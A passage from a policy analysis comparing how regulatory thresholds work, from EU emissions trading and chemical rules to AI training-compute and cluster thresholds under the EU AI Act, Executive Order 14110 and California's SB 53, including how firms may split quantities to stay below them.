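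Developers would also have to give the notice before release, as the EPA requires for most new nanoscale forms. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, regulators cannot use a designation to recall the copies.

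## Installed capacity or actual throughput

A regulator that wants advance notice has to use a quantity it can measure beforehand. Nobody knows in January how much gas a factory will burn by December, but the size of its boilers is on record. The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) therefore covers plants with a capacity above 20 megawatts (MW), and uses the tonnes they emit only to decide how many allowances they must hand over.

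### Adding up the boilers

The operator adds up the rated thermal input of the plant's fuel-burning units, including boilers, furnaces, dryers, engines and flares, but leaves out units below 3 MW. The rating is usually the manufacturer's figure for the most heat a unit can take in continuously. The original *Annex I* (2003) had the same 20 MW threshold, but its general rules didn't exclude small units. The version that the EU's Court of Justice applied in 2021 also left out units that burn only biomass, and a 2023 reform added an exclusion for whole plants that get more than 95% of their emissions from qualifying biomass. If the total exceeds 20 MW, the plant's permit also covers emissions from units below 3 MW.

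The three plants in the table are invented. All burn natural gas, which releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat.

| Plant | Units | Sum that counts | Use over the year | CO2 a year | In the ETS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy | Boilers of 8, 7 and 6 MW, two heaters of 2.5 MW | 21 MW | 4 MW on average | 7,000 t | Yes |
| Brewery | One boiler of 19 MW | 19 MW | 90% of capacity | 30,000 t | No |
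| Greenhouse | Eight heaters of 2.9 MW | 0 MW | 60% of capacity | 24,400 t | No |

The brewery emits more than four times as much as the dairy but stays outside the scheme. At an allowance price of €70 a tonne, this saves it about €2.1 million a year, less the value of any free allowances it would have received. The greenhouse has 23.2 MW of burners, but none of that capacity counts because every heater is below the 3 MW minimum. The dairy could leave the scheme by scrapping its 6 MW spare boiler, which would cut its total capacity to 15 MW without saving any gas.

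### When an idle boiler counts

Apollo Tyres tried something less drastic at its Hungarian factory, which had three steam boilers, each able to take in more than 12 MW. Software limited them to 8.991, 8.791 and 8.962 MW, and the company always kept one switched off, which capped their combined input at 17.953 MW. In March 2020 the Hungarian government fined it about €81,200 for emitting greenhouse gases without a permit. Apollo could stay under the permit threshold only if both restrictions counted, because three boilers at their software limits add up to 26.7 MW and two at full rating come to more than 24 MW.

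A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice how to add up a plant's capacity, and the Danish case collection MRF (2021) reproduces the answer in full. The calculation starts from the maximum rating of every unit, whether or not the plant uses it. The Court reasoned that if a temporary cut in firing could take a plant out of the scheme, plants would keep moving in and out, and authorities would struggle to enforce the rules on permits, monitoring and handing over allowances. Operators also need to know their duties in advance. The judges added that the directive lets countries exclude reserve units that have run for no more than 300 hours in each of three years, so a unit is not excluded automatically just because it is idle.

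The court did accept limits on capacity that the operator can't undo without major technical work or the authority's permission, provided the authority can verify that they are permanent. The operator has to supply the evidence. Apollo had gas records, daily boiler logs and an operating permit that showed two boilers running at a time, and the Budapest court had to decide whether that was enough. The MRF commentary predicts that the same test will apply to other thresholds based on technical capacity. American air permits use a similar concept, potential to emit, which also accounts for enforceable limits.

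The test seems right to me in principle for any capacity trigger, because a regulator that ignored a permanent limit would count capacity the firm no longer has.

### Releasing small emitters

A capacity threshold covers plants that emit little, like the dairy, so the directive adds a throughput test. Under Article 27, a member state may exclude a plant that emitted less than 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent in each of the previous three years. If the plant burns fuel, its rating must also be below 35 MW. Emissions from biomass don't count toward the limit. The plant must face equivalent measures, such as a national carbon tax, and it returns to the scheme if its emissions reach 25,000 tonnes in a year. *Small installations and hospitals exclusion*, a glossary entry on the scheme, describes the exclusion as a way to cut small emitters' administrative costs.

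By the same calculation for gas, a 20 MW plant emits 25,000 tonnes a year at 71% of capacity, and a 35 MW plant does so at 41%. Many ordinary factories run below those levels. A 40 MW standby plant fails the 35 MW test however little fuel it burns, though a separate article lets countries exclude plants that emit less than 2,500 tonnes.

Under the consolidated text of *Directive 2003/87/EC* (EUR-Lex, 2003), a plant that changes its production processes to cut emissions, and so no longer exceeds 20 MW, may stay in the scheme until the end of the current or next five-year period. A factory that replaced a gas boiler with an electric one in 2027 could stay until 2030 or 2035. Factories would probably stay to keep the free allowances they would otherwise lose by cutting their emissions. The dairy couldn't use this option if it only scrapped a spare boiler.

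There is little evidence on how many firms have sized their boilers to stay below 20 MW, though Apollo is one clear case of a firm managing its capacity around the threshold. Economists have mostly used the threshold to estimate the scheme's effects by comparing firms in it with similar firms outside it. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre, for example, found that the scheme had raised low-carbon patenting among covered firms by roughly 10%. These comparisons work best if firms ended up on one side or the other more or less by accident, so widespread resizing would make them less reliable.

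When a capacity threshold covers an underused plant, the operator has to write a monitoring plan, report every year and pay a verifier, although the member state can often exempt the plant. A busy small plant below the threshold has no carbon price on its emissions. Sweden and Finland partly solved this second problem by choosing to include small district-heating boilers in the scheme. A second EU trading system, due to start in the late 2020s, will go further by making fuel suppliers hand over allowances for the fuel they sell to road transport, buildings and smaller industry. The brewery will then pay through its gas bill whatever the size of its boiler.

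The directive also required the Commission to report by 31 July 2026 on whether to lower the 20 MW threshold from 2031. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026), published that month with a proposal to reform the scheme, does not include such a cut in its list of main changes. The list does include a lower capacity threshold for several types of ship, which would enter the scheme at 400 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) instead of 5,000. The Commission's reasons are effectiveness and fair competition between ship types.

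### Counting after the event

A yearly throughput trigger does not count idle equipment, but a firm may not know until late in the year that it has crossed the threshold. A factory that processes 2,200 pounds of a listed chemical a month passes the Toxics Release Inventory's 25,000-pound threshold in December, and by then it needs records going back to January. This works because the inventory requires only a report on a year that has ended. It would work badly for a permit, because the factory would already have done what the permit was meant to control. REACH requires registration before a firm reaches one tonne, so the firm has to forecast its own output.

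Training compute is also a throughput total, but an unusually predictable one. A developer chooses the size of a large run when it books the processors, whereas a dairy's gas use depends on the weather and the price of milk. The AI Act relies on this predictability when it requires a developer to give notice once it knows its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The forecast can still be wrong if the developer extends a run that is going well or adds more reinforcement learning than planned.

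### The cluster trigger in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 had a capacity trigger as well as a training trigger of 10^26 operations. The capacity trigger applied to a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order.

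The time a cluster needs for a training run is the run's total divided by the cluster's speed:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, because processors wait for data and for each other. At 35% of that speed, the same run takes 33 days.

| Training total | At full rated speed | At 35% of rated speed |
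|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (the order's biological threshold) | 17 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 10^25 (the EU's threshold) | 28 hours | 3.3 days |
| 10^26 (the American threshold) | 11.6 days | 33 days |

The cluster trigger covered sites that could cross the training threshold in about a month. A cluster a tenth as fast would need 11 months at 35% utilization, and the order did not require its owner to report it.

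A boiler has one rated input, but a processor's rating depends on the numerical precision used. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers, so a cluster reaches 10^20 operations per second with about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,500 at 8-bit. The order did not specify the precision, so the owner of 80,000 H100s could have argued that its cluster was above or below the threshold.

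None of the current compute laws in the EU, California or New York has a capacity trigger, and the federal cutoff under discussion in late 2026 is also a training total. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has a much stricter capacity rule. It would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, the point above which the treaty would ban training, so the low number makes more sense as a way to keep track of processors before someone combines them.

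### Data centres by installed power

The EU already uses a capacity threshold to decide which data centres must report, for energy policy purposes. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a Commission regulation of 2024 require data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their energy use, water use, waste heat and renewable power every year. The Commission publishes only aggregate figures.

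The 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is low enough to include any site where a developer could train a large model. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.3 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts can run about 390 of them. At 35% of rated speed, they would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations in a year, less than half the AI Act's threshold. A cluster of 10^20 operations per second would need roughly 130 MW, about 260 times the reporting threshold. The register also covers many sites that store bank records or host websites and have no AI processors.

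Power is also an unstable measure of compute. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 0.78 trillion operations per second per watt, and the H100, from 2022, performs 1.4 trillion. A 10 MW data centre that replaced A100s with H100s would gain about 80% in computing capacity with no change in its reported power. A 20 MW gas boiler, by contrast, burns the same amount of gas at full load whether it dates from 1990 or 2020. An AI regulator could use installed power to identify relevant buildings, but would then have to ask about the number and type of processors.

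### Inference and training across several sites

Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a user. It adds nothing to the model's training total, so the training trigger doesn't show the regulator how widely a developer uses its model. Cluster capacity gives a rough upper limit on that use. Suppose a model needs 2 trillion operations to write each word fragment, and a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second achieves a tenth of that speed at this work. The cluster can then write 5 million fragments per second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model working at 50 fragments per second each. The cluster's rating doesn't show which model it runs, or whether it runs one at all.

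| Case | Over 10^26 training operations? | Cluster over 10^20 per second? |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 1.5 × 10^20 serves chatbot users and trains nothing | No | Yes |
| The same cluster trains several models with 5 × 10^25 operations each | No | Yes |
| Four sites of 4 × 10^19 share a run of 2 × 10^26 for 41 days | Yes | No |
| One cluster of 2 × 10^19 trains for 11 months and reaches 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

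The durations assume 35% of rated speed. A developer could avoid the cluster trigger by splitting a run across sites, because the order counted only machines in a single data centre. This was already possible when the order appeared, since Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced about five weeks later, across several data centres. The training trigger handled split runs better because it counted operations wherever they took place, but it depended on the developer's own records. Outsiders can use satellite images and electricity bills to confirm that a large cluster exists, but they can't easily see how many operations went into one model.

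A law could use both measures, as the ETS does. Cluster owners would register by capacity, then report which training runs above a certain size they had hosted and how much of their capacity went to inference. The regulator could compare these reports with the developers' own totals. If the owners of the four sites in the table each reported 5 × 10^25 operations for the same developer in the same weeks, the total would be 2 × 10^26, and the regulator could ask the developer to explain why it had reported no run above 10^26.

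Such a law would soon raise Apollo's question about limits. The owner of a cluster rated at 1.2 × 10^20 might claim to run it as two separate clusters of 6 × 10^19. If the division were only a software setting that an administrator could reverse in an afternoon, it would fail the Court of Justice's test unless reversing it required the regulator's permission. The owner would have a stronger case after removing the fast network links between the two halves, provided an inspector could check the cables.

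## Whose quantity counts: entities, sites and modified products

A firm can reduce its quantity physically, for example by pulling the cables out of a cluster. It can also do so on paper, by dividing the quantity between two companies, two sites or two calendar years. Whether dividing it this way works depends on the counting rule, which determines whose amounts go into the total.

### Legal entities under REACH

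REACH's yearly total for a substance includes what a firm handles in mixtures. A firm that imports 30 tonnes of paint containing 2% of a solvent and 50 tonnes of cleaner containing 1% of it in a year has imported 1.1 tonnes of the solvent. That is above the one-tonne threshold, so the firm has to register the solvent.

REACH counts tonnage separately for each legal entity. Two sister firms that each import 0.9 tonnes of a substance need not register, while one firm that imports 1.8 tonnes must. REACH does consider the whole group when setting fees, because a firm's small-business discount depends on the staff and turnover of linked companies as well as its own. Lawmakers therefore had a group test available but did not apply it to tonnage. Setting up a second import company probably costs much less than a registration, though it isn't clear how many groups have done so to avoid registering.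 The EU's carbon levy is stricter, since authorities must disregard arrangements that mainly serve to keep an importer below 50 tonnes.

A firm can also stay below the threshold by splitting its imports between calendar years, for example by importing 0.9 tonnes in December, 0.9 in January and nothing else in either year. For older substances that a firm had handled for at least three years in a row, REACH once used the average of the three preceding years. A firm that had imported 0.4, 0.7 and 1.6 tonnes averaged 0.9, so it could import 1.6 tonnes again in the fourth year without registering. Averaging spared firms from registering because of one unusual year, but it also gave growing firms extra time. The Commission ended it after 2019, and the calendar year now applies to everyone.

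Above one tonne, firms that handle the same substance have to submit their hazard data together. Under Article 11 of the European Union regulation, a lead registrant files the classification, the study summaries and any test proposals for the others. Each firm files its own identity, production and uses. A firm may file the shared part separately if joining would cost it too much or expose valuable secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of data, but has to explain why.

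Joint submission lets firms share the cost of tests, but each firm needs only the data for its own tonnage band. If five firms each import 90 tonnes of a substance, none of them has to propose the 90-day toxicity study, as a single importer of 450 tonnes would. REACH partly makes up for this later, because authorities consider the combined tonnage of all registrants when they choose which registered substances to evaluate in depth, and they can demand tests beyond a firm's band. This doesn't help with the sister firms at 0.9 tonnes, because they never registered.

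A maker outside the EU can choose to combine its importers' quantities by appointing an "only representative" inside the EU, who takes over the importers' duties. Suppose a Korean maker sells 300 kilograms a year to each of ten European importers. None of them reaches a tonne, but a representative would be responsible for all three tonnes and would have to register. The maker may still prefer this, because any larger customers then don't have to register and it doesn't have to reveal its recipe to them. A representative who acts for two foreign makers keeps a separate total for each.

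### Sites and activities in the Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) totals a chemical's quantity by facility, meaning everything on one site, or on adjoining sites, that one owner or a group of commonly controlled companies owns or operates. Moving a factory's paint shop into a subsidiary doesn't lower the total, because the subsidiary's pounds still count. But an owner with two plants 30 miles apart, each processing 20,000 pounds of a chemical, doesn't have to report on either.

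The TRI also sets separate thresholds for making, processing and otherwise using a chemical. A plant that makes 24,000 pounds of a chemical, buys and processes another 24,000, and uses 9,000 for cleaning handles 57,000 pounds without having to file a report, while a plant that handles only 10,500 pounds, all for cleaning, must file one. Once a facility passes any of the three thresholds, it must report its releases from all three activities.

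The EPA still applies a separate threshold to each activity, but its lower thresholds for persistent chemicals have greatly reduced the amount a facility can handle without reporting. Before 2000, a facility could handle almost 60,000 pounds of mercury unreported by spreading it across the three activities. Now it can handle just under 30 pounds unreported.

### "Adjacent" plants under the Clean Air Act

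For Clean Air Act permits, the EPA treats separate pollution sources as one plant if they are under common control, stand on contiguous or adjacent properties, and belong to the same industrial group. Two neighbouring asphalt plants that could each emit 60 tons a year form one major source of 120 tons if the same firm runs both. If the firm sells one to an independent company, each falls below the 100-ton threshold.

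A federal appeals court considered the meaning of "adjacent" in *Summit Petroleum v. EPA* (2012). Summit ran a gas processing plant in Michigan and about 100 wells, which were 500 feet to eight miles from the plant and spread over some 43 square miles. The plant alone could emit slightly less than 100 tons a year of sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, so adding emissions from the wells would make it a major source. The EPA counted the wells as adjacent because they and the plant depended on each other. The court rejected this by two votes to one. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical distance, regardless of how the sites work together. The dissenting judge found the word ambiguous and would have deferred to the agency.

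The EPA first issued a memo confining the ruling to the four states in that court's circuit, but another appeals court struck the memo down in 2014. In 2016 the agency decided that oil and gas production equipment counts together if it is on the same site, or on sites that are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. In 2019 it adopted physical nearness as the test for other industries as well. The quarter-mile limit is easy to check, but an operator can also keep a new well from being counted with existing ones by placing it just beyond that distance.

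An owner can also split a plant's expansion over time. At an existing major plant, a project that would raise nitrogen oxide emissions by 40 tons a year or more generally needs a new preconstruction permit, so an owner might divide a 60-ton expansion into two 30-ton projects. The EPA adds projects together if they are substantially related, technically or economically. It presumes that projects three or more years apart are not substantially related.

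### Cumulative compute under the AI Act

The AI Act counts computation per model, regardless of site or calendar year. Its weak point is the definition of a model. If each new version counted as a new model with its own total, a developer could keep training for years without reaching 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle broadly. It begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, even after release. The result is still treated as the same model. The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The next table applies this rule to an invented model.

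| Step | Operations | Does it count? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^24 | Yes | 7.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 0.4 × 10^24 | Yes | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| Training a reward model, which scores outputs | 0.3 × 10^24 | No | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| Safety tests | 0.2 × 10^24 | No | 7.4 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes | 9.0 × 10^24 |
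| More reinforcement learning, six months after release | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes | 10.5 × 10^24 |

The last step takes the total past 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission, even if it sells the result under a new name. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pre-training and monitor it throughout the model's life.

If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because developers may not be able to tell that data from other public text. Computation for failed experiments doesn't count either if they only taught the researchers something. If a developer merges two existing models or starts training from an older model's weights, the computation behind those weights counts.

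Developers only need an estimate that they believe is accurate to within 30%, so a developer could honestly estimate 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that used 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, which avoids the ambiguity that Executive Order 14110 left for clusters.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

REACH has a fairly clear test for when a firm that modifies another firm's product has made a new one. A firm that blends a registered solvent into paint is a user, but if it reacts the solvent into a different substance, it has manufactured that substance and its own tonnes count. Fine-tuning changes a model gradually, so the Commission had to choose a point at which the modifier becomes the model's provider, the Act's term for whoever is responsible for it.

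Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines apply this test only to downstream companies, never to the original developer.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's working test for whether a model is "general-purpose", which requires more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The cases below are invented.

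| Original model | Modifier adds | Limit for the modifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25, total known | 8 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | No provider duties |
| 3 × 10^25, total unknown | 8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| 9 × 10^24, total known | 2 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | No provider duties, though the sum is 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^24, total known | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | Provider; the sum of 1.25 × 10^25 creates the presumption of systemic risk |

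In the second case, the rule is three times stricter for the modifier because of the original developer's secrecy. The third case is closer to that of REACH's sister firms. If the original developer added the 2 × 10^24 operations itself, it would have to notify the Commission. If another company adds them, the combined total still passes 10^25, but neither company has to do anything unless the Commission designates the model.

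The rule includes some protection against deliberate splitting. Work that another company does on the original developer's behalf counts as the developer's own. In unclear cases, such as fine-tuning through a developer's online service, the Commission may look at who controls the model's weights. But it is unclear how the rule applies to a series of independent modifiers. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original computation, the last version has used 90% more computation than the original, and perhaps none of them has become its provider.

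The Commission chose a relative limit because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than fine-tuning a small one. A fixed limit would therefore burden modifiers of large models for fairly minor changes. This argument works well for ordinary fine-tuning, but a relative limit also rises with the computation used to train the original model. A company could add 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the Californian threshold for an entire model, to a model trained with 10^27 and not become a provider in the EU.

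At the lower end, the limit can be cheap to reach. The limit for modifying an 8-billion-parameter model trained with 7.2 × 10^23 operations is 2.4 × 10^23, which would cost about $170,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the limit is 3.3 × 10^22, or about $23,000.

A modifier of an ordinary model has fairly light duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as documenting the changes and the new training data. The FAQ presents the one-third limit as high enough to exempt most fine-tuning. If the original model poses systemic risk, the guidelines presume that the modified version does too, so the modifier takes on the much heavier duties that apply to systemic-risk models. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do.

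In 2025 the European Commission thought that few modifications would pass the limit, and described the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule is only indicative, not binding law. In May 2026 the official download page for the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the July 2025 version. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later set of answers, in which a modifier's duties depend on the degree of modification and on operational control over the result.

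There has been little enforcement so far. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. They concerned safety and security, and training data and copyright. Neither subject would normally require the office to check a modifier's compute calculations.

### Fine-tuning and distillation in American law

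Under California's SB 53, as in the EU, the total for a developer's new version of a model includes the compute used to train earlier versions. Later fine-tuning counts however small its share, so a developer that has used 9.8 × 10^25 operations on a model crosses the threshold by fine-tuning it with another 3 × 10^24.

SB 53 treats downstream companies quite differently from the EU. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A company that adds 4 × 10^25 operations to a model another firm trained with 9 × 10^25 has not used more than 10^26 itself, so it seems to fall outside the law, even though the EU would make it a provider. A company that adds 3 × 10^26 operations to a model trained with 10^27 would be a frontier developer in California but might have no obligations in the EU.

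SB 53 has a mismatch like the one between fees and tonnes in REACH. The $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties includes a developer's affiliates, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computation one person used. If two affiliates each contributed 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model, they could argue that neither had reached 10^26. A court might well reject this argument, but clearer wording would have prevented it.

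SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This compute limit was fixed, so it equaled 30% of the training compute of a model at the 10^26 threshold, close to the EU's one-third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

Distillation is harder to count. The European Commission's total for a student model includes the computation used to generate private training data but excludes the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses 10^24 to generate data with it, and trains a student with 5 × 10^24. The student's total is 6 × 10^24, below the European threshold, though much of its ability may come from the teacher. The developer may still have duties for the student,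 because the Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. If the student is part of the teacher's lifecycle, the duties that apply to the teacher extend to the student. The guidelines do not settle whether a student with its own pre-training run is part of that lifecycle.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The 2026 rewrite uses wording close to California's, which doesn't mention distillation.

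### Estimates for reuse, expansion and inference

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed adjustments for four techniques that can improve a model while keeping its total training compute low. When they wrote, Executive Order 14110 was still the main American rule, and it was unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning.

| Technique | Proposed adjustment | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
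|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original computation | Counts in full when the original developer does it | Counts in full |
| Reuse, including distillation | Assume a saving of up to about 10x | Generating private data counts, the teacher's training doesn't | Not mentioned |
| Expansion (enlarging a trained model and training it further) | Assume a saving of 20% to 76% | The starting model's computation counts | Probably counts as a material modification |
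| Extra inference | Convert it into equivalent training computation | Counts only when it generates training data | Not mentioned |

The 15% figure comes from evidence that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once the fine-tuning used 14.4% as much computation as the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that fine-tuning can have much larger effects on narrow tasks.

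A later experiment shows how large these gains can be. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Training the original model took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of thumb of six per parameter per token, so the fine-tuning added about 0.0007%. The fine-tuned model solved 15 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, up from 8 for the original. Its score on a set of difficult science questions rose less, from 49% to about 57%.

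Such a change would trigger neither the 15% floor nor the one-third rule. But the result comes from one model and a small test of 30 questions. The original model had probably already learned much of the mathematics, and part of the gain came from longer reasoning before each answer. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of computation can bring out a narrow skill, but weaker evidence that it can create a new one.

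Developers have also moved well beyond 15%. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing that reinforcement learning used about as much computation as pre-training. A law that counted only pre-training would leave out about half of such a model's total.

The proposals for reuse and expansion would add a potency weight to the total. With a tenfold weight for reuse, the 8-billion-parameter model would count as 7.2 × 10^24 instead of 7.2 × 10^23, still below the European threshold. An expanded model with a total of 5 × 10^24 operations would count as anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25, so the figure chosen from the 20% to 76% range would determine whether the law covers it. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings, and call for better ones. Later work that narrows the range for expansion is hard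 to find.

They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference computation per answer than is optimal usually cuts training computation by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more cuts it by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In December 2024, just before the proposals appeared, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 in one setting and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation. This shows that extra inference can help, but not how much training it replaces, because nobody trained a larger model to match the second score.

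A regulator also couldn't add inference to a total that developers have to forecast before training, because the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control how long users run the model for each answer. The same weights could count as 10^24 operations on one user's computer and 10^26 on another's.

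## Low-volume exemptions for new chemicals

A firm whose output stays below a threshold can still have regulatory obligations. In the European Union, a company that makes 900 kilograms of a new chemical a year doesn't have to register it. In the United States, the same company must apply for an exemption and wait for an answer, because the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires notice of a new chemical whatever the volume. The American low-volume exemption is therefore a shorter review, while the EU usually requires no review below one tonne a year.

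### The 10,000-kilogram exemption

TSCA lets the EPA exempt a new chemical from the full 90-day review if the agency finds that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk". The low-volume exemption dates from 1985, with an initial limit of 1,000 kilograms a year, which the EPA (1995) raised to 10,000. The agency typically receives hundreds of applications for this exemption a year, probably at least a third of its new-chemical filings, but a reliable total of exemptions granted is hard to find.

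The current terms are in *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The applicant describes the chemical, its impurities, its uses and the sites where it will be made, and submits any test data it already has. The EPA takes two or three days to check that the application is complete, then has 30 days to review it. It refuses the exemption if the chemical may cause serious health effects or significant environmental damage under the expected conditions of use, or if the agency cannot settle the question in 30 days.

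If the applicant doesn't know how much workers will be exposed, the agency assumes more exposure than the most exposed person would receive. It also assumes production of the full 10,000 kilograms unless the applicant agrees to a lower binding limit. A firm that plans to make 2,000 kilograms of a fairly toxic dye may therefore have a better chance of approval if it agrees to that limit.

Approval ties the holder to the sites, uses and safety controls in its application. A firm that said it would make a non-volatile liquid generally has to apply again before switching to a powder that workers could breathe in. The holder has to tell its industrial customers about the restrictions. If it learns that a customer is ignoring them, it must stop supplying that customer unless it sends a written warning within 5 working days and gets a written assurance within another 15.

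REACH applies its one-tonne threshold to each firm separately, but the EPA considers firms' combined volume. A second company that wants to make the same chemical gets a low-volume exemption only if the combined volume would still not present an unreasonable risk. If the combined volume is the only obstacle, the EPA asks the first company to give up its exemption unless it certifies within 21 days that it has started production or soon will, so an unused exemption can't block a competitor.

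The exemption stops binding its holder when the EPA adds the chemical to the national inventory of existing chemicals, usually because some firm has completed the full review and started production. By February 2024, more than 460 exemptions covered chemicals already on the inventory, according to the EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). About 125 of those chemicals were on its confidential part, so a holder might not have known that its chemical was listed.

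The EPA can also withdraw an exemption later, but the process is slow and lenient. A holder already in production can object within 15 days and continue production while the agency decides. A holder that loses but acted in good faith can still continue by filing for a full review, unless the EPA intervenes. In 1995 the agency reported that it had revoked no exemptions after the review period in nine years. It had proposed a simpler withdrawal procedure in 1993, but left it out of the 1995 rule after companies said the risk of having to stop suddenly would lead applicants to file for full review instead.

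### What the EPA expected at ten times the volume

The EPA exempted low volumes because smaller quantities generally mean less exposure. It also said that, in its experience, very few chemicals made at 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms a year were significantly riskier than those made below 1,000. Its exposure estimates were less reassuring. It said that the number of consumers exposed grows about tenfold from the lower volume limit to the higher one.

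| People exposed to one chemical | Up to 1,000 kg a year | Up to 10,000 kg a year |
|---|---|---|
| Workers making it (average) | 4 | 8 |
| Workers processing or using it (average) | 12 | 141 |
| Consumers, as a fragrance in shampoo | About 7.6 million | 76 million |
| Consumers, in a spray adhesive | About 9,800 | 98,000 |

Ten thousand kilograms of a chemical comes to 0.13 grams per person if 76 million people use it in shampoo, and about 100 grams per person if 98,000 people use it in adhesive. The EPA pointed out that the concentration of a chemical in a product doesn't depend on how much of it the manufacturer makes. A volume limit therefore restricts how many people a harmful chemical can reach but does little to protect each of them, so that protection has to come from the 30-day review.

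Volume was an equally poor guide to water pollution. For a single site processing 10,000 kilograms, the EPA estimated concentrations in the receiving stream from below 0.0005 to 5.2 parts per million. The same 1995 rule created a second exemption, for chemicals with low releases and exposures, which has no volume limit but normally allows only 0.001 parts per million in surface water. The agency described this exemption as a more direct gauge of risk, since production volume is "only an indirect indicator", but kept the volume exemption because it was cheap to run. The EPA expected the rule as a whole to save the government $1.3 million to $1.5 million for every 1,000 new-chemical filings, and most eligible chemicals to reach the market at least 60 days sooner.

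### PFAS under the exemption

PFAS, a group of very persistent fluorinated compounds, also came to market through the low-volume exemption. By most counts, the EPA had granted about 600 exemptions for them by 2021. If every holder had produced the full 10,000 kilograms a year, the total would have been about 6,000 tonnes a year, though actual production was probably far lower.

In April 2021 the agency announced that new PFAS were unlikely to qualify for the exemption. It then asked holders to withdraw existing exemptions voluntarily, and by April 2024 they had withdrawn 56, or roughly 9% of the total. The agency has not revoked the rest as a group, but it said in 2024 that it might revoke some case by case, taking into account their importance for semiconductors, electric vehicles and defence.

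Between 2021 and the 2024 rule, the EPA reviewed eight new applications for PFAS and refused them all. It classified each substance, or an expected breakdown product, as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT). It noted uncertainties in five of the eight cases, and where it could not score a property such as bioaccumulation, it treated the substance as potentially meeting the criterion. This cautious treatment of missing data differs sharply from the EU's approach at low tonnages.

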